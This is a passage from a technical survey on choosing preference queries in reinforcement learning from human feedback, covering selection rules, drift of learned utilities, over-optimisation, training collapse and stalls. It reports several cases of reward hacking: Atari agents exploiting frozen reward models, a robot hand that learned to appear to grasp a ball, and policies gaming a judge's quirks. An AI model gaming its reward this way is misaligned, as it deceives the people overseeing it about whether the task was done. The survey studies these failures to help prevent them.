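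Even AERO seems to use more answers than necessary. Sending the judge only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement gave a final win rate of 66% after 10,400 answers, compared with 64–65% after about 27,000 with the automatic boundary. The 15% result comes from a single run, and the same judge answered the queries and measured the win rate.

Independent tests were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a style-corrected score of 17.0% before either method, 17.2% after training with AERO and 17.7% after online DPO. These differences are well within the margin of error. AERO also took about 160 GPU hours for three runs of a smaller model, compared with 67 for online DPO.

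### Why the results disagree

| Study | Responses to choose from | Who answered | What the program chose | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current model | A simulator trained on human choices | Pairs | Better |
| Oh and colleagues | Several from the current model | Reward models and GPT-5 | Prompts and pairs | No consistent advantage |
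| Melikidze and colleagues | One from each of 30 models | A large language model | Pairs | Better or worse, depending on the rule |
| Zhao and Jun | One recorded pair per prompt | People | Prompts with their pairs | Better |
| Singhal and colleagues | 20 from the current model | A reward model | Prompts | Better |

The studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training. Oh and colleagues compared chosen pairs with random pairs from the latest model, so their baseline already included much of the benefit that Asghari and colleagues got from online updates. A method could therefore do only slightly better than random pairs and still do much better than offline training.

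The selection rules also differ in whether they directly measure disagreement between plausible utilities. The rule Oh and colleagues used does not, while Asghari and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues both used an ensemble to do so and found a benefit. DPO is unlikely to be the obstacle, since AERO uses it too. However, when Asghari and colleagues trained without a separate reward model, they could not get results competitive with their online algorithm, so a reward model may be useful for more than choosing questions.

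Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current model are informative enough for random pairs to work well. This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the studies that found a benefit also used responses from the current model. But the pool of responses does limit which pairs a rule can choose. Large contrasts between strong and weak responses are rarer when one model writes them all than when 30 models of very different abilities do, so the results for DeltaUCB may not carry over to a single model.

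The choice of evaluator could make selection look better than it is. In the main tests of Asghari and colleagues and of AERO, the same scorer answered the queries and judged the results. A program that learns the scorer's quirks faster would appear to learn human preferences faster. Oh and colleagues showed how misleading this can be when they found win rates above 90% alongside large losses in accuracy. The objection applies less to Zhao and Jun, who predicted human choices, and to Melikidze and colleagues, who used separate benchmarks.

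Finally, the studies have different aims. Zhao and Jun's rule is meant to identify the better response in every pair, and close calls help with that. DPO also uses each pair to make the model more likely to write the winner and less likely to write the loser, so a clear contrast is useful even when the answer is predictable. This difference explains only part of the conflict between the two kinds of rule, because contrast rules also trained better reward models in the study by Melikidze and colleagues. Their pool of 30 models may explain that result, but nobody has tested both rules on the same pairs.

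A decisive experiment would start from one online loop and change only how it picks pairs. Each version would use the same starting model, prompts and number of sampled responses. People would answer the queries, seeing random pairs, pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, pairs with a large contrast, or closely matched pairs, depending on the version. The researchers would run each version with DPO and with a separate reward model, and repeat the comparison with a pool of responses from many models. Other people would judge the trained models, and the researchers would use standard benchmarks to check for lost abilities. Each version would need more than three runs, because a single collapse can change the average a lot.

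The main result would be how many human answers each version needs to reach the same quality. If choosing pairs for disagreement took far fewer answers than choosing random pairs from the same responses, the savings would come from asking informative questions. If only the contrast rule helped, and only with the varied pool, the benefit would come mainly from having access to better and worse responses.

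## How the learned utility drifts

Whichever pairs it picks, an online loop trains its policy on a utility that it is still learning. Over a long run, the utility and the policy can both move away from what the person wants, even if every answer is honest. Four different things go by the name of drift:

- *Revision:* the estimated utility changes as new comparisons arrive.
- *Over-optimisation:* the policy moves to behaviour that nobody has judged, where errors in the utility give bad behaviour high scores.
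- *Staleness:* the program keeps using scores and values that it calculated with an older utility.
- *Sampling bias:* the queries do not represent the behaviour that the utility has to score, which distorts the fit if the utility model is wrong.

### Revision

The drift that Wirth and colleagues had in mind is revision, which is harmless if the changes shrink toward zero. Suppose a program keeps asking about one pair that the person finds equal, and estimates the gap in utility with the Bradley–Terry model. The tenth answer moves the estimate by about 0.2, the hundredth by 0.02 and the thousandth by 0.002, and the moves go in both directions. A designer can check whether the changes are shrinking by recording the predicted answers to a fixed set of pairs after every update, though a utility that has settled can still be wrong. Large changes late in training have some other cause, such as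 a change in the person's own preferences.

While the reward estimates are still changing, they can disrupt the policy's training. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. For the robot tasks, they also adjusted how strongly the algorithm encouraged random actions, because its usual settings can result in too little exploration when the reward changes. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on the first answers before the policy started learning, because the policy might otherwise have learned bad behavior from an untrained reward model and never unlearned it.

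The scale of the utility can also change, because comparisons determine only differences in utility, and these may grow as people answer more queries. Ibarz and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was very sensitive to this scale. Every 100,000 steps, they rescaled the reward model's outputs to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 on the clips that people had judged.

### Old experience, new scores

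Many reinforcement learning programs store each step the system takes, along with its reward, and reuse these records many times in training. This reduces the number of trial runs needed, but a stored reward goes out of date when the utility changes. Suppose the delivery robot moved forward one metre and bumped into a chair when the estimated weight on bumps was −0.5, and the program stored a score of 0.5. Later answers lower the weight to −2, so the same step should now score −1. Training on the old score would teach the robot that moving forward a metre is worth bumping into a chair.

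In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues deal with this by *relabelling*. Every time the reward model changes, the program recalculates the score of every stored step and continues training on the new scores. They report that this makes much better use of both the robot's experience and the person's answers. Earlier work used the same idea. The 2016 loop also recalculated the utility of every recorded step, and Ibarz and colleagues stored no rewards, using the current reward model to calculate them when needed.

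Relabelling corrects scores at once, but learned values take longer to correct. The value of an action includes the expected scores of everything that follows it. If turning left leads to a bump ten steps later, and the program updates each step's value from the next step's value, the lower score must pass back through ten values before the robot stops turning left. The 2016 loop avoids this lag by solving for all the values again after each change of utility. Programs that learn only from fresh runs have no old scores to correct, but they need more runs.

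Relabelling also assumes that the newest utility is the best. If the latest update made the utility worse, relabelling spreads the error through the whole record.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Over-optimisation can start from selection alone. Suppose a program scores several equally good trajectories, and each score contains an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average out over all the trajectories, but the program runs the one with the highest score, which has the largest error in its favour.

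| Number of candidates | Excess in the top score if all are equally good | True quality of the top scorer if quality varies as much as the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

All figures are in standard deviations. When the number of candidates, n, is large, the excess grows roughly as √(2 log n), so it keeps growing but slows down a lot. Training a policy has a similar effect because it searches through far more behaviour than anyone could list.

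The last column covers the more realistic case in which some candidates really are better. Half of the top scorer's apparent advantage is then real and the other half is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and errors:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

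Errors of this kind make the program overestimate the quality of its choices, but choosing from more candidates still improves the result on average. True quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the behaviour that people compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of response length. If longer answers were always better among the responses people saw, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a policy trained on it will keep lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping.

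### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of answers, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of six billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, this model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised responses against the smaller models, and treated the large model's score as the true score.

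They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling writes *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each had moved from the original model by *d*, the square root of the relative entropy. For best-of-*n*, the relative entropy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten responses and 5.9 for a thousand. The true scores followed two curves:

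best-of-n: score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), about 37% of the corresponding distance. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

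Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed more reliable under optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had a similar effect to stopping training early and did not raise the true score at any given distance from that point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO.

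### What happens when the questions stop

Christiano and colleagues trained some Pong players without new queries, and these fell into endless rallies, an early example of over-optimisation. Training with new queries used about the same number of answers, so the difference came from when the program asked. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so the early clips presumably taught the reward model that missing the ball is bad but little about scoring, and an endless rally is ideal under such a utility.

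Ibarz and colleagues showed that a reward model can fail even when it is fully trained. They froze reward models from their most successful runs on nine Atari games and used them to train new players from scratch. In no game did the new players do significantly better than players trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed, a failure often called *reward hacking*. When people kept answering queries during training, performance sometimes dropped for a while, particularly if the answers contained mistakes, but the researchers saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen models.

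New queries work because when the utility scores some behaviour too highly, the policy produces more of it, and it soon turns up in queries. The person prefers the alternative, the next fit lowers the behaviour's score, and the policy shifts to other behaviour.

However, a query can reveal a fault only if it pairs a faulty trajectory with a better one. If a share *p* of the trajectories has the fault and the program draws both sides of each pair at random, 2p(1 − p) of the queries contrast a faulty trajectory with a sound one. That is about 2% when 1% of trajectories are faulty, 50% when half are, and 2% again when 99% are. Once a policy produces the fault almost every time, the queries therefore reveal little about it unless the program compares new trajectories with older ones. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement may not help either, because the members often share the same error.

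### When new answers do not help

When answers come slowly, the policy trains for too long before mistakes in the learned utility are corrected. In the example with 1% faulty trajectories, a person who takes four seconds per query sees a pair that reveals the fault about once every three minutes, and a simulated robot can practise a great deal in that time. Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors' irregular work somewhat hurt performance in the Atari games, because answers given in a burst all concern what the policy is doing at that time. One contractor's unusual schedule also made progress uneven on a one-legged robot.

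People will not correct a fault they cannot see, however quickly they answer queries. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. In such a case, each new answer strengthens the wrong behaviour. Their own experiments could not detect this problem because the same model gave the answers and defined the true score.

Sometimes the reward model learns the wrong reason for a preference. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted reward models to 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three tasks. The models predicted new comparisons well, but the policies trained on them usually failed:

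| Task for the robot arm | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned utility | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned utility scored the failing policy higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures.

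In the feeding task, almost every recorded run brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a low signed distance, which is negative behind the mouth, instead of a low absolute distance. A spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth (−20) would therefore score better than one 10 centimetres in front (10), despite being twice as far away. The policy learned to push the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards, so the policy learned to fold the arm up and spin it.

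Tien and colleagues also tried fresh queries. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten trajectories from the latest policy with one another and with all the older ones. The reward model still predicted test comparisons almost perfectly, but the problem remained. They describe this test as preliminary, and it doesn't show whether more trajectories per round would have worked. Penalising the policy for departing from the behaviour in the original data made performance worse, because the policy exploited the penalty too.

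No number of answers can make up for information the reward model never receives. Hiding the food's position from the reward model cut the success rate in a version of the feeding task from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't see the food, so the reward model needed the missing information more than the policy did.

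### How much repeated rounds gain

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the value of asking again. Suppose a program divides the same total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh answers at each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final true score rises by

β × d × log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.69βd to the score, so the gain over a single round is 0.69βd for two rounds, 1.39βd for four and 2.08βd for eight. The α term does not change. New rounds correct errors that come from unfamiliar behaviour, but each new reward model has new random errors that selection can favour. Pooling the answers from all rounds should reduce the random errors, but assuming constant α and β leaves out this benefit.

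Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small language models and simulated answers. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, fitted a new reward model and retrained the policy. The gap between the learned and true scores narrowed each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy from the original model each round gave the best results. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling, though the difference was smaller with larger reward models.

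Continuing to train the same policy worked worse than restarting, although restarting discards the policy's progress. Policies that had over-optimised early rarely recovered, even with better reward models later. Prolonged training had left their responses with little variety, so neither people nor the training algorithm had much to choose between. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

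Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of scores from the learned and true utilities, because averages can hide errors among the highest scores, which the policy is trained to achieve. In every round, the mismatch shrank at first and then grew again as the policy moved further from the responses people had compared.

How far a policy should move therefore depends on how many answers support it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from the same arithmetic as choosing the highest of *n* scores. *M* comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the program knows nothing about the quality of the rest. So it can't expect to do better than the best of 2M random draws. A policy that stays close to its starting point also has a limit on how selective it can be. Up to a constant, the two limits together give

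largest gain ≈ √ min(log M, K)

where K is the relative entropy between the final policy and the original. Once K exceeds log M by much, further optimisation mostly chases errors. Since log 10 is 2.3, ten times as many answers justify only about 2.3 more units of K. In the simplest version of the model, increasing the number of answers from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

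The researchers checked how the gain depends on M by using a reward model of 70 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its answers and recorded the best true score each could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation when the answers had no noise. It fitted clearly better than formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker, and the two fitted equally well for the smallest reward model.

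The limit assumes that the program chooses all its pairs before it sees any answers. A loop breaks this assumption because its policy improves and then writes new responses from that better starting point. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work, so nobody yet knows how far a loop can move safely on a given number of answers.

### When chosen queries distort the fit

Choosing queries doesn't bias the learned utility if the model of the person is right. The likelihood is the probability of the answers given the pairs, so an unusual set of pairs affects only how precise the estimates are. If the model is wrong, the best-fitting utility depends on which pairs the program asked about.

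Suppose the delivery robot can stand still, drive at 1 metre per second or drive at 2. The true utilities are 0, 2 and 1, because the person likes movement but finds the top speed alarming. The program assumes that utility is a weight times speed. The person prefers the middle speed to standing still 88% of the time, but prefers the top speed to the middle speed only 27% of the time. Both pairs differ by 1 metre per second, so the program has to fit both with a single probability that the person prefers the faster option, and it settles on the average over all its queries.

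If half the queries are of each type, the average is 57% and the fitted weight is 0.30, so the robot drives at top speed. If only a fifth of the queries involve standing still, the average falls to 39% and the weight to −0.44, so the robot stays still. The person's preferences were the same in both cases, and neither fit results in the middle speed.

A loop can swing between these two errors. While the robot drives at top speed, new queries compare that speed with the middle one, and the answers push the weight down until it becomes negative. The robot then stands still, new queries compare standing still with moving, and the weight rises again. In this example the loop never settles on a good policy, even though every query concerns the robot's current behaviour. A utility that peaks at the middle speed would solve the problem. Random queries from a fixed range of behaviour would stop the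 swings even with the wrong utility model, but the fit would still be wrong.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues provide the nearest experimental evidence in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah and varied how long its policy practised between batches of queries. Total practice ranged from one million to eight million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. They then froze each learned utility and trained new policies on it from scratch. When the original policies had practised longer, they ran better, but the new policies ran worse.

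In a typical run of eight million steps, most of the clips showed good running. The utility could rank good runs but had little information about a beginner's clumsy behaviour, so it gave a new policy poor guidance. The program had drawn its pairs at random, so a sample can become lopsided simply because the policy improves. A selection rule that concentrates on the best behaviour would probably make the imbalance worse. McKinney and colleagues did not find the same effect of practice in a simpler grid world.

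That simpler world had two rooms, and the policy earned a reward for staying in one of them. It rarely visited the other room, where a single reward model sometimes gave a square a high score for no reason. New policies that headed for such a square earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures. If the five models' errors are independent, averaging cuts their standard deviation from 1 to 0.45, and the top score among 100 equally good candidates exceeds their true value by 1.1 instead of 2.5. Averaging would not remove errors that all five models share.

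More recent evidence is mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct existing reward functions, then trained new policies on the corrected versions. These policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than were used to learn the corrections. The study recommends training a new policy for about as long as the original.

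These results seem to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' success in restarting the policy each round. Which comparisons the program kept may explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues collected the same number in every round, including the first, when all the responses came from the original model. Their reward model therefore always had data on the kind of responses the policy gave when it restarted. McKinney and colleagues' most practised policies had stopped behaving clumsily before the program had asked for many comparisons of clumsy behaviour.

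### Late collapse in online training

An online loop can break down even with a constant supply of fresh answers. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier algorithms of this type improved at first and then collapsed. The reward model kept learning throughout, so a frozen utility did not cause the collapse.

The problem appeared in the step that trains the language model. For each pair of responses, the program multiplies the update for a response by

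signal = p − ½

where *p* is the predicted probability that a person prefers that response to the other one. If *p* is 0.8 for one response, its signal is 0.3 and the other's is −0.3. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely by the same strength. A separate penalty holds the language model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

The remedy was to add a small positive constant, ε, to every signal:

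signal = p − ½ + ε

With an ε of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, the two signals become 0.35 and −0.25. Two equally good responses, which previously had no effect, now both become slightly more likely. Training no longer collapsed in the experiment. Returning to a version saved before the collapse, or making smaller updates to delay it, also avoided the damage but led to lower win rates.

Asghari and colleagues do not explain the collapse. It may happen because making a response less likely doesn't control what replaces it, so probability can shift to text that the model would never normally write. The program builds each response from the five most likely continuations at every point, so a constant added to every signal keeps moving probability back to likely text. If the program sampled from the model's full range of output, the constant would cancel out on average. Nobody has tested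 this explanation. If it is right, the collapse is a fault in how the policy learns, and better answers or a more accurate utility would not have prevented it. The losses of general ability that Oh and colleagues measured could have a similar cause, although their loop used DPO and a different update.

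## Why a loop stops learning

A collapse is easy to notice because the policy gets worse, but a loop can also stop improving without getting worse. In a *stall*, further answers no longer improve the policy, although the system could produce behaviour that the person would prefer. In *convergence*, the policy stops changing because the system cannot produce anything better. A delivery robot that drives as well as its motors allow has converged, even if the person would like a faster robot.

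The learning curve is flat in both cases. For example, the plateau that Wirth and colleagues found in the swing-up task doesn't show whether a much better swing was possible. The person can't tell either, because they judge only the pairs the program shows them. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues call obtaining a representative set of preferences a key problem. The causes below are listed roughly in the order they arise during a run.

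### When every run looks equally bad

Acrobot is a simulated arm with two links that has to swing up to a goal. Each run lasted at most 500 steps, and the simulated person preferred whichever run reached the goal in fewer steps. Two failed runs therefore tied, which gave the program no preference to fit. Few runs reach the goal under a random policy. If 1% did, four comparisons of random runs would have only an 8% chance of including a success. Until a run succeeds, the program has no preferences to fit, so the policy doesn't change and the next batch of runs is also random.

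Wirth and colleagues avoided this stall by ensuring that every trial produced a preference within the first three turns. After 15 turns, their loop had a median score of −211.3, compared with −385.2 for EPMC, an earlier method. The score appears to be −1 per step, so their loop typically reached the goal in about 211 steps and EPMC in about 385. These scores measure how well the loop learns after its first preference, but not how long that preference would otherwise have taken to arrive.

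Part of the difficulty came from the simulated person, who considered only the time to the goal. A human might favor the failed run that swung higher, just as people rewarded partial progress in Enduro, but this works only if progress is visible. PEBBLE's early practice and the demonstrations Ibarz and colleagues used also help, but practice can produce varied movements without any useful ones, and demonstrations require someone who can do the task.

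### Questions about behaviour the policy has left behind

Once the policy improves, its early trajectories go out of date. A program that picks queries from its whole record may keep asking about them. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *query–policy misalignment* for queries about behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. The answers may make the utility more accurate overall but have little effect on what the policy does next. For example, a robot learning to grip blocks gains little from a comparison of two ways to fall over.

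In the tests, PEBBLE chose queries from a store of 100 trajectories. If it had drawn pairs at random, 81% of the pairs would have contained none of the ten newest trajectories, and about 1% would have contained two of them.

Hu and colleagues first showed the problem in a navigation task with eight answers. Random selection and ensemble disagreement both often picked clips from places that the policy no longer visited. Drawing clips at random from recent trajectories worked better. They then measured how probable the queried clips were under the current policy in three walking and running tasks. PEBBLE's queries were improbable, and restricting them to recent trajectories, with no other change, made them more probable and considerably improved performance.

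Their full method, QPA, makes two more changes. Half of the experience used to train the policy comes from recent trajectories, and the program cuts each judged pair into 20 shorter pairs to get more training data for the reward model. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
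| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

Results varied a lot between runs. For the walking quadruped, both methods had a standard deviation of about 301, so the difference of 179 could be due to chance. QPA also did better than PEBBLE on the running task with 100 answers from the researchers themselves.

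PEBBLE chose its queries by ensemble disagreement in these tests, while QPA chose at random from recent trajectories. Misalignment may therefore explain some of the disappointing results for selection rules. It can't explain all of them. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues avoids misalignment because it trains only on fresh runs, and choosing by disagreement did not reliably help there either.

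The remedy depends on how many recent trajectories the program keeps. If it keeps too few, the two clips in a query tend to be alike. QPA lost its advantage in the quadruped running task when it kept 50 trajectories instead of ten. It also stopped improving on some tasks once it no longer received answers.

Hu and colleagues support their approach with a bound on how wrong the program can be about the value of its current policy:

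average error in value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error of the learned reward in the situations the policy reaches, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and α is the error in calculating values from the learned reward. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in value. Reward errors in other situations don't affect the evaluation of the current policy, but they matter for improving it, because a better policy may reach those situations.

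*UBP2* takes the opposite approach and ranks pairs from the whole record, to avoid missing informative ones. Hu and colleagues found that drawing 20% or 50% of queries from the whole record made QPA worse, but they drew those queries at random. *UBP2* selects pairs that combine high predicted preference with uncertainty about the reward, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Never showing the person anything better

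Restricting queries to recent behaviour can also stall learning. Suppose the delivery robot has two routes, and the person would prefer the second, but the policy takes it only once in 1,000 runs. Twenty queries show 40 runs, so there is a 4% chance that the second route appears in any of them. Meanwhile, the answers improve the robot's driving on the first route, and policy updates may make the second even rarer. The policy is at a *local optimum*, meaning it is better than similar policies but worse than a very different one.

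*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows this happening to QPA in a navigation task. After the same four answers, QPA and the paper's own method, PB², had both learned to favour the upper left of the map. After 20 answers, QPA was still there, while PB² had found a path to the area with the highest reward.

PB² trains three policies at once. One of them, the anchor, maximises the learned utility. Each of the others maximises

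learned utility + λ × log q

where q is the probability that a classifier, given only the current state, identifies the right policy. The bonus is largest in places that the other policies don't visit, and λ sets its strength. A policy receives the bonus only while its learned utility is at least 90% of the anchor's. Queries compare clips from different policies, which also makes them easier to tell apart.

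In the navigation task, PB² averaged −211 after four answers and QPA averaged −406. After ten answers, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 compared with −127 for PB², so on average the local optimum only delayed QPA. In a maze, PB² averaged 146 after 20 answers and QPA averaged 111, but after eight answers PB² had the lowest score of the five methods. Each average comes from five runs, and the scores vary widely between runs.

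Driss and colleagues also tried giving each policy its own reward model from an ensemble, without the bonus. This version did about as well as QPA in the walking tasks, because the reward models soon became very similar. Adding policies helps only up to a point, since they all share the same answers. Three or four worked best. The 90% threshold can also exclude behaviour that the system needs to try. If the learned utility wrongly scores a good route at 80% of the anchor's score, a policy that takes that route gets no bonus.

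Language models can stall in the same way when the best response is improbable. One common remedy adds a bonus while fitting the utility, favouring utilities under which some policy scores highly. This is meant to raise the scores of untested responses, but Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that it can fail. Because the calculation includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, the bonus favours high scores for responses that model already writes often. With the standard penalty, the bonus doesn't change the resulting policies, and with several related penalties, it pulls them towards the starting model. Li and colleagues correct the bonus to favour rare responses, and the corrected versions generally did better than training without a bonus.

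The number of comparisons needed also depends on the opponent. Suppose the current response is 5 units of utility better than the starting model's, and a new one is 6 units better. Against the starting model's response, the current one wins 99.3% of the time and the new one 99.8%. Distinguishing these rates takes about 2,000 comparisons for each response. If people compare the two directly, the new one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, therefore periodically replace the opponent with the latest trained policy. They prove that the number of answers needed then grows polynomially with the range of utilities instead of exponentially.

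*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defends sampling without a bonus, which also takes less computation. Whether this explores enough depends partly on the penalty. If utilities span a range R and the penalty has strength β, the best policy under that penalty gives every response at least exp(−R/β) times its original probability. When R/β is 2, this minimum is 14% of the original probability, so ordinary sampling will keep producing alternatives. When R/β is 20, it is about two billionths. Even a strong penalty doesn't help sampling find a response the starting model almost never writes.

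### Certain of the wrong utility

A program may also misjudge better behaviour even when it sees it. A model is *misspecified* if no setting of its weights can reproduce the true pattern of answers. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) warns that the posterior then becomes unreliable or biased, even though it keeps narrowing.

In the earlier robot example, the program models utility as a weight times speed, although the person likes the middle speed best. When half its queries involve standing still, the fitted weight is 0.30, with a typical error of 0.20 after 100 answers and 0.06 after 1,000. By then the program assigns almost all probability to a positive weight, which would make the top speed best. It calculates that another answer would yield only about 0.0007 bits, so if it weighs information against the burden of asking, it would probably stop. The robot would then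 keep driving at the top speed, which alarms the person.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested how misspecification affects chosen questions. Simulated people accepted or declined gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The program assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability. After 100 questions, it predicted the choices for all 200 gambles. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times.

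When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, choosing questions by information gain produced good predictions sooner than choosing them at random. In the main test, the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Choosing questions by information gain then produced systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random. This is because selection by information gain concentrates on gambles that would be informative if expected utility theory were correct, so the wrong theory is not fit to the whole range of gambles, as it is with random questions.

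*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) found a milder effect in simulated moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. The program modeled each choice as a weighted sum of features, but the simulated people used if-then rules, combinations of features, or facts that the program lacked. The larger the mismatch, the smaller the advantage of questions the program chose over random ones after 30 answers. With if-then rules and few features, the chosen questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse.

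Wrong assumptions about how people choose can do even more damage. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot observed five actions by a simulated person who was still learning which options were good, but it assumed that the person already chose almost optimally. For some kinds of learner, the robot's estimate of the true reward was worse after the observations than before. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes how a robot that is wrong about which options a person had may conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they do want. Comparison loops largely avoid this error because the program supplies both options.

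*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, when a system learns from demonstrations, a tiny error in its model of the person can cause a large error in the reward it learns. But in the paper's experiments, the learned reward consistently improved as the model of the person became more accurate, so the worst case seems to be unusual.

Sloman and colleagues suggest several remedies. The program can assume that answers are noisier than they are, though it then draws weaker conclusions from each one. In a test where the program fitted a straight line to data from a curve, assuming ten times as much noise removed the disadvantage of chosen questions. Designers can also test whether the model fits, or add exploratory questions and accept some loss of efficiency. A more flexible utility, such as a Gaussian process, addresses the cause directly, but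 its estimates are harder to interpret. None of these remedies adds a feature that the program doesn't measure.

### When the options are nearly equal

Late in a successful run, the remaining improvements may be too small for people to judge reliably. Suppose the size of the reward gap between two trajectories is known, but the program assigns each a 50% chance of being the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's answer gives 0.47 bits of information about which is better if the gap is 2, but only 0.007 bits if it is 0.2, about 66 times less. For small gaps, the information falls with the square of the gap, so reducing the gap to 0.02 cuts the information by about another factor of 100.

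The benefit of knowing which option is better also shrinks as the gap narrows. With a gap of 2, the majority of three answers is right 96% of the time, which raises expected utility by 0.92 compared with guessing. With a gap of 0.2, it takes about 270 answers to be 95% sure, and they raise expected utility by only 0.09. On average, each answer about the larger gap raises expected utility roughly 900 times as much.

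Park and Collins had this problem with their simulated walking aid. They grouped test pairs by gap size and left out the group with the smallest gaps when counting the queries needed, because they could not reliably estimate when its error would fall to 10%.

Stopping at this point counts as a stall because slightly better behaviour exists, but it is often the right decision. A person adjusting their own walking aid has little reason to spend nine hours on 270 two-minute comparisons for such a small gain. The case for continuing is stronger if millions of people will use the same policy, because a small gain for each person adds up.

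Small gaps can also add up within a run. Ten successive improvements of 0.2 total 2, and a loop that stops at the first near-tie gets none of them. The difference is easier to see between policies several updates apart, provided the updates in between were improvements.

A small measured gap means only that people don't consistently choose one option; the difference may still be important. If a robot's grip fails once in 1,000 runs, a pair of short clips will almost never show the failure, and people will judge a dangerous grip and a safe one about equal. Stopping would then be a serious mistake, and so would asking the same question more often. People need evidence that shows the difference, such as longer clips or a record of failures.

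### Telling the causes apart

Two kinds of data help with diagnosis. *Held-out comparisons* are answers the program doesn't use to fit the utility. *Random audit queries* are pairs the program draws at random from a wide range of behaviour, ignoring its selection rule. That range should include behaviour from old policies, any available demonstrations, and policies trained separately from the main one.

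| Cause of the stall | What to look for | Check that would support it |
|---|---|---|
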